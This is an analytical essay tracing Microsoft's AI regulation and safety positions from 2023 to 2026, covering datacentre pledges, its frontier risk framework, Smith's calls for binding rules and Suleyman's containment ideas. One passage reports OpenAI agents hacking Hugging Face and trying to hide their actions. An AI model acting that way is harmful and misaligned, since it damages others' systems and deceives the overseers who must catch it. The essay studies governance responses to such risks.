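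A separate rate can still leave residents with higher bills. In many regions power plants sell into a shared market, and a large new buyer raises the price for all customers until somebody builds more plants. Microsoft's answer is to add supply. It says it has contracted for 7.9 gigawatts of new generation in the wholesale market that covers much of the Midwest, more than twice what it uses there. That figure seems to be maximum output. Solar panels in the Midwest average perhaps a quarter of their maximum, so if most of the capacity were solar, it would supply far less than the comparison suggests. New transmission lines can also take seven to ten years to build, while a datacentre can open in two or three.

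Microsoft limited its promises to datacentres that it builds, owns and operates. It also rents capacity from other companies, and in 2024 it was by far the largest customer of CoreWeave, so a town beside a rented datacentre would need a promise from the datacentre's owner. Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Vows Its Data Centers Won’t Boost Consumer Power Costs* (2026) called the plan an attempt to head off customers' anger and found it unclear how Microsoft would achieve its goals. State commissions set electricity rates, so Microsoft cannot keep its promise about power costs on its own.

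The water promise has a similar gap between rates and totals. Microsoft wants to cut its water-use intensity, the water it uses for a given amount of work, by 40 per cent by 2030. If it doubled its datacentre capacity in the same period, it would still use 20 per cent more water. A newer design, now running in Wisconsin and Georgia, recirculates its cooling liquid and needs no drinking water for cooling. Microsoft also promised to return more water to each water district than it takes from it, which is a better measure for a dry town than a company-wide average.

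The plan repeats many of the testimony's requests to government, including faster permits, quicker grid connections and more training for skilled trades. It also asks for special electricity rates for large users, common rules for publishing water use, and recycled water as the normal supply for datacentres where possible. In 2023 Microsoft had proposed telling a regulator about large training runs because of the risks of powerful models. Its 2026 promise to publish how much water its datacentres use in each region responds to concerns about local water supplies.

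Microsoft said it would adapt the plan for other countries, and it published a Canadian version in April. *Building AI infrastructure the Community-First way in Canada* (2026) applies the same principles to Canadians' questions about prices, energy, water and jobs.

### Calls for binding rules in October 2026

By autumn 2026 Smith was asking for regulation again, saying in interviews that milk and washing machines had to meet more safety rules than AI did. *Microsoft president says AI faces fewer safety rules than milk* (Revell, 2026) reports that he wanted global rules with an emergency brake and incident reports.

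According to The News International's *Microsoft president reveals a surprising gap in AI regulation*, companies would have a legal duty to report incidents and to tell victims when a rogue AI agent had acted against their systems. Independent testers and government bodies would evaluate new products before release.

The emergency brake differs from the 2023 safety brake, which was only for AI that controlled critical infrastructure. In October 2026 Smith described a brake that developers could use on any model that got out of control, so it would have to work on the developers' own computers.

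Smith's demands put him at odds with the White House. In September Trump had persuaded several technology companies to sign an accord on regulating themselves, with safeguards and independent auditors. Engadget's *Microsoft's president says AI is less regulated than a carton of milk* names Elon Musk and signatories from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia, but none from Microsoft. One critic told the BBC that the accord lets companies "define what counts as safety". Smith praised the accord but thought voluntary promises were no longer enough, because the less responsible companies were the ones to worry about.

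Trump argued for self-regulation on the grounds that American companies must stay ahead of China. Smith had made much the same argument in January 2025, when he warned against slowing American companies with regulation. In October 2026 he said that models had become powerful enough to threaten the world's cybersecurity and that it was time for rules.

Smith wanted Britain to lead, Constantin (2026) reported in *Microsoft's Brad Smith says AI needs global safety rules, led by UK*. He told an interviewer that people in Washington do not see London the way they see Brussels, which he considered a strength. An American administration that resents EU regulation might accept similar rules more easily from Britain. However, British law does not yet require companies to submit their models to the AI Security Institute for testing.

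## What Microsoft still supports, and explanations for the change

By January 2025 Microsoft had stopped asking the US government for a licensing law, but it continued to write safety rules for its own models. It also signed the EU's code of practice and kept publishing reports on how it manages AI risks. In September 2026 its chief executive welcomed calls to slow development of the most advanced AI, and a month later Smith was asking for binding rules again. Any explanation of why Smith asked for less in 2025 has to account for these steps too.

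### Standards at the Senate hearing of May 2025

The hearing on winning the AI race was partly a dispute about NIST, the standards agency whose framework Smith had put first in his 2023 blueprint. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted to return to bills that had stalled the year before. One would have authorised NIST's AI Safety Institute to develop standards, and another would have set up a certification regime, according to a commentary from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman, called standards a "code word for regulation".

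Altman largely agreed with Cruz. On the idea that NIST should set AI standards, he said "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful", according to Tech Policy Press. He also said it would be "disastrous" to require developers to vet their systems before release, two years after he had asked the Senate for a licensing requirement. Smith talked mostly about exports, saying the race with China would depend above all on whose technology the rest of the world adopted.

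Microsoft still applies the four functions of NIST's framework when it develops new AI systems. In 2023, though, Smith wanted federal agencies to require this of their suppliers, and following a standard by choice is much weaker support than asking a government to mandate it.

### Microsoft's own thresholds

In May 2024 Microsoft and fifteen other AI developers made voluntary safety commitments with several governments' support. Microsoft published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) in February 2025, a month after Smith's essay on the golden opportunity. The framework set thresholds for three dangerous abilities: helping make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, helping carry out cyberattacks, and doing expert work without supervision. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) adds loss of control and harmful manipulation, but Microsoft is still working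 out how to test for these and has set no thresholds for them.

A model goes through four stages:

1. Staff screen it on benchmarks of general abilities such as scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering. They do this during the main training phase, after it, after the fine-tuning that follows, and before release, then at least every six months.
2. If the model performs at the frontier, testers examine it for the dangerous abilities. They try to draw out its best performance, for example by connecting it to useful tools, and rate each risk as low, medium, high or critical.
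3. A high or critical rating requires stronger security and safeguards. Testers then rate the model again.
4. Executive officers decide whether to release it, on evidence that every risk is now low or medium and that the benefits outweigh what risk remains.

If Microsoft finds a risk that it cannot reduce enough, it promises to pause development and deployment until it can.

The ratings depend on who gets help and with what. A model is a medium risk if it gives a scientist with a doctorate some help with a known biological weapon, a high risk if it gives meaningful help to someone with an ordinary science education, and a critical risk if it makes the task much easier for a person with few skills. For unsupervised work, the scale runs from tasks that take a person less than an hour to full automation of AI research.

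Models may climb this last scale quickly. Suppose Microsoft's current model can handle four hours of work, a medium rating. If the length of tasks that models can handle keeps doubling every four to seven months, the rate that the UN's scientific panel cites, a successor would handle 24 hours of work, or three working days, within about 10 to 18 months, and would probably rate as high. Microsoft reviews the framework at least once a year, which is barely often enough to keep up with that pace.

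Testers may also consider how much a model adds to what people can already get elsewhere, including from open models. If a rival published a model that helped science graduates make a known weapon, Microsoft could give a lower rating to an equally capable model of its own. This makes some sense, because withholding the second model would protect few people, but it also means one careless developer can lower the standard for everyone else.

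The framework mainly covers models that Microsoft trains itself. Another company's model is covered only if Microsoft fine-tunes it with more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, the cutoff would be 2 × 10^25, twice the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Few companies would adapt a model on that scale, so Microsoft can sell a customised version of a partner's model without running these checks. If only the developer knows the original figure, Microsoft uses a third of 10^25 instead, a sixth of the cutoff in the example.

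Most of the duties in Smith's proposed licence have a counterpart in the framework.

| Licence that Smith proposed in May 2023 | Microsoft's framework of February 2026 |
|---|---|
| The developer tells an agency before a large training run | Microsoft reports on dangerous abilities where regulation requires it, or where it thinks a report appropriate |
| Outside experts test the model before release | Outside experts take part to the extent that Microsoft's own specialists judge suitable |
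| Release in stages | Release to trusted users first, where appropriate |
| Monitoring after release, with information for the agency | Monitoring for abuse, with reports to authorities as appropriate |
| Only licensed datacentres, which meet security standards | Encrypted weights and restricted access on Microsoft's own infrastructure |
| The agency permits or refuses release | Executive officers permit or refuse release |

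The last row matters most because in 2023 Smith offered senators a licence as the alternative to trusting Microsoft, and the framework relies on that trust. Microsoft's internal auditors and board oversee the framework, and employees can report problems anonymously, but nobody outside the company can stop a release unless a law gives them that power.

Microsoft's commitment to outside testing also seems to have loosened. In July 2023, Microsoft (2023) pledged that before releasing any new, highly capable model it had trained, it would have one or more independent outside experts test it. Under the 2026 framework, outsiders may get access to the model, or they may only review tests that Microsoft has already run. Microsoft employees outside the team that built the model decide which. The framework does not withdraw the older pledge, and Microsoft could honour both.

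### Reports and the EU code

Smith had promised a yearly transparency report in the blueprint, and the second came out on 20 June 2025, according to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft’s 2025 Responsible AI Report Shows Deeper Governance and Global Reach* (2025). It described tools that look for risks in images, audio and video as well as text, and stricter checks before Microsoft releases a major model. The report itself, Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), also listed the company's work on international governance among the year's achievements, and described the purpose of that work as helping to "accelerate adoption" and letting organisations use AI across borders. Smith had given the Senate much the same goal six weeks earlier, when he argued for exports.

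Microsoft also takes part in the reporting scheme that the OECD runs for the G7's code. Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission describes the same dangerous abilities as the company's own framework. Microsoft had hoped for this kind of reuse in 2024.

MLex's *Microsoft commits to EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025) reported on 31 July that Microsoft had signed the EU code, two days before the AI Act's rules for model developers took effect. Signing is only modest evidence of enthusiasm, because the rules also apply to companies that don't sign. But Microsoft did have a choice, since Meta refused to sign.

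Microsoft then revised its framework in response to the EU code and new laws in California and New York, according to the change log for the 2026 edition. It added the two new dangerous abilities, matched the range of models it screens to those the laws cover, and adjusted how often it repeats its tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assesses such documents against 65 criteria from industries like aviation and nuclear power, notes that legislators also use company frameworks as a reference. A company's voluntary commitments can therefore become legal requirements for it.

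### Suleyman's humanist superintelligence

In September 2023, a month before he proposed the scientific panel, Suleyman wanted governments to license powerful AI systems, according to Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023). His central idea then was containment, which meant keeping AI under human control. He has kept the idea at Microsoft but now talks less about the public bodies that might enforce it.

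On 6 November 2025, Suleyman announced a Microsoft team to build what he called humanist superintelligence. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) described it as very advanced AI that works on particular problems, has limits on its autonomy, and always serves people. He distinguished containment (securing and controlling a system) from alignment (making it care enough about humans not to harm them). He thought developers would have to do both continually because a superintelligence would keep improving itself, and he wrote that nobody he had met could explain how to guarantee its safety. He told Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, that "We cannot just accelerate at all costs".

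Medicine was his best example of a narrower system. He reported that Microsoft's diagnostic software had solved 85 per cent of the difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes as puzzles, while doctors solved about 20 per cent at most. He argued that specialised systems like this are easier to contain. Their autonomy may be easier to contain, but a system with expert knowledge of disease could also help someone spread one. Another of his three examples, an AI companion that helps everyone to learn, act and be productive, is not narrow.

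Suleyman's essay does not propose a successor to the panel he called for in 2023, and it names no other international body. He described a collective action problem, in which developers with less safe systems may move faster, and said that solving it would require coordination between companies and governments. He welcomed a discussion of laws and norms but proposed none. His personal website still carries *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*, alongside a newer essay that lists ten practical steps for containment. He introduces the steps by saying that provable verification is the way to turn containment into an engineering discipline.

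In the November essay he also rejected the idea of a race to build AI that matches people at every task, six months after Smith had testified at a hearing on winning the AI race. The two positions are partly compatible, because Smith meant a race to get products adopted worldwide, which a company could win with models that were somewhat less capable than its rivals' but cheaper or easier to trust.

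### September 2026

In July 2026 a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and code, and at times tried to hide what they had done. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of the most advanced models, with independent evaluation and coordination between companies and countries. Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supported him. Nadella said that Microsoft welcomed "deliberate pacing" (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*).

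The next day, 14 September, Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct for its in-house MAI models. Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* lists the main rules. A model may not resist correction or shutdown, expand its own goals, or hide its reasoning from the people who review it. If it can finish a task only by breaking a rule, it should fail the task. Some prohibitions are absolute, including the one on helping with weapons of mass harm. The policies of the business that runs the model rank below these, followed by the wishes of the individual user.

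Microsoft had worked on the code for five or six months, according to the Reuters interview with Suleyman in The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*. Work therefore began in the spring, before the attack on Hugging Face. The company gave the public six weeks to comment and planned to use the resulting code in training models from 2027 onwards.

Training a model to accept shutdown is different from the safety brake of 2023, which was a switch that the operator controlled. A trained model will probably accept shutdown most of the time, and the brake is for when it doesn't. Microsoft plans to test 15 basic behaviours, such as openness and support for human autonomy. InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026) says that the examples in the appendix are artificial conversations that one of Microsoft's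 own models generated. In one, the system has to stop a file transfer without undoing the steps it has already completed. Agents with access to real computers, like those that attacked Hugging Face, may behave differently from a model in a conversation.

The code would not have prevented that attack because it covers only MAI models, which Microsoft has positioned as an alternative to the OpenAI technology it has relied on for years. Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct* reported that Microsoft cited recent hacking campaigns with AI agents as a reason to act quickly but did not name the Hugging Face incident, which involved its partner's models.

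Suleyman was less discreet, telling Reuters that the attack was "a warning shot", that the laboratories should coordinate to keep control of the technology, and that it was a good time to "take a breath". Four days after the code appeared, he told CNBC that regulation "is not a nasty, dangerous word", according to Financial Express' *Microsoft AI chief backs slower development calls after OpenAI’s ‘Hugging Face’ incident*. He praised the standards bodies through which industry, the public, consumer protection agencies and Congress had made other products trustworthy. Eastern Eye's *AI Could Become a ‘New Silicon Species’, Says Mustafa Suleyman* reported that he asked on the BBC for more openness about training and independent scrutiny of how models behave.

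Suleyman also accused a competitor, Anthropic, of training its model Claude to think that it may be conscious and have rights. He argued in an essay, summarised in CBS News' *AI doesn't have rights or feelings*, that such a system might be impossible to control. Anthropic's own document says only that these questions are deeply uncertain. Suleyman accepts that his fear is a hypothesis researchers still have to test, according to TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft AI, Suleyman*.

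### A changed government in Washington

If Microsoft changed its requests because the government changed, the requests should have shifted around the November 2024 election, and mainly in what it wrote for Washington. Both are roughly true. In May 2024 Microsoft still described licences for datacentres and official approval of models. By 3 January 2025 Smith was warning against heavy-handed regulation. The documents are eight months apart, so their timing is consistent with the election being the cause but doesn't prove it.

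Microsoft's position changed less outside Washington. It published its framework in February 2025, signed the EU code that July, and revised the framework to match European and state laws. Altman's change of mind also suggests that the companies were responding to Washington, since a shift there would more easily explain why both moved together. But Microsoft and OpenAI were also partners with large plans for datacentres, so they had business reasons in common.

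The idea that Microsoft simply followed Washington doesn't explain why Smith asked for binding rules in October 2026, when Trump still preferred self-regulation. A company that only followed Washington would have praised the White House accord and asked for nothing more. Smith's own reason, the threat to cybersecurity, is believable after the attack on Hugging Face, but it doesn't explain why he asked for no such rules in 2025, even though he expected models to keep improving.

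### Commercial interest

Almost any position can look self-interested afterwards, so this explanation is useful only if it predicts which rules Microsoft would support. If it is right, Microsoft should favour rules that cost its rivals more, oppose rules that limit its own sales, and change its positions when its business changes.

Smith's position on chip exports in 2025 fits this explanation well, since he defended the security standards and opposed only the caps. The history of licensing fits less well. If Microsoft had wanted licences in 2023 to shield established companies, as critics said, it would have had the same motive in 2025, yet it stopped asking for them. Perhaps it thought Congress would refuse, but in that case politics in Washington would explain the timing.

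Microsoft's position as a developer did change later. Its agreement with OpenAI had barred it from pursuing its own research on human-level AI and capped the size of the models it could train, according to Fortune (2025). Suleyman called the cap "a big limitation". If the cap was already in place in 2023, the licence for models would have applied mostly to OpenAI and its competitors, and Microsoft would have given up little by pledging to have outsiders test its own highly capable models.

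Once the restrictions ended in late 2025, Microsoft would itself have needed such a licence. It had dropped the subject of rules on models ten months before it announced its own superintelligence team, and it came back to regulation about a year after the announcement. This timing doesn't fit an explanation based on self-interest, under which Microsoft would have resisted such rules once the restrictions ended.

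A subtler version of this explanation is more convincing. Microsoft says in its code that it will accept some loss of generality, autonomy or ability in return for control. A company with that plan loses less from a slowdown than one trying to build the most capable model. It could even gain if customers come to prefer suppliers that look cautious, and Suleyman's criticism of Claude would help with that. But Microsoft also sells OpenAI's models to its cloud customers, so it loses some business with each delay at OpenAI. Which effect is larger depends on contracts and sales figures that the companies do not publish.

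### Continuity with a different emphasis

A third possibility is that Microsoft's views hardly changed and Smith emphasized different parts of them to different audiences. If so, we would expect Microsoft to have mentioned the same safeguards in every period, including 2025, and not to have disowned its earlier proposals.

In October 2023 Microsoft told the British government that it and OpenAI had agreed on capability levels at which they would review a model before its first release. Microsoft's February 2025 framework and its successor use the same kind of threshold. Microsoft has also kept staged release, protection of model weights and yearly reports since 2023. The 2025 framework is the most relevant here because Microsoft published it between Smith's essay and his testimony, when he was asking the government for very little.

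The role of the state did not last. Under the 2023 proposal, a public agency could have refused a release, but from 2025 only Microsoft's officers could. This is more than a change of emphasis because it changes who makes the final decision, particularly since Smith had told senators that the company's word should not be enough. His silence on this point in one testimony could have been tact, but he also left it out of the January essay, where he chose the subject himself.

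In October 2026, Smith asked for compulsory incident reports and outside evaluation before release, which would restore some of the outside control. These requests are closer to the blueprint than to anything he asked for in 2025, and they suggest that he never came to think such rules were wrong. They are still less than he wanted in 2023, unless a government could stop a release after a bad evaluation.
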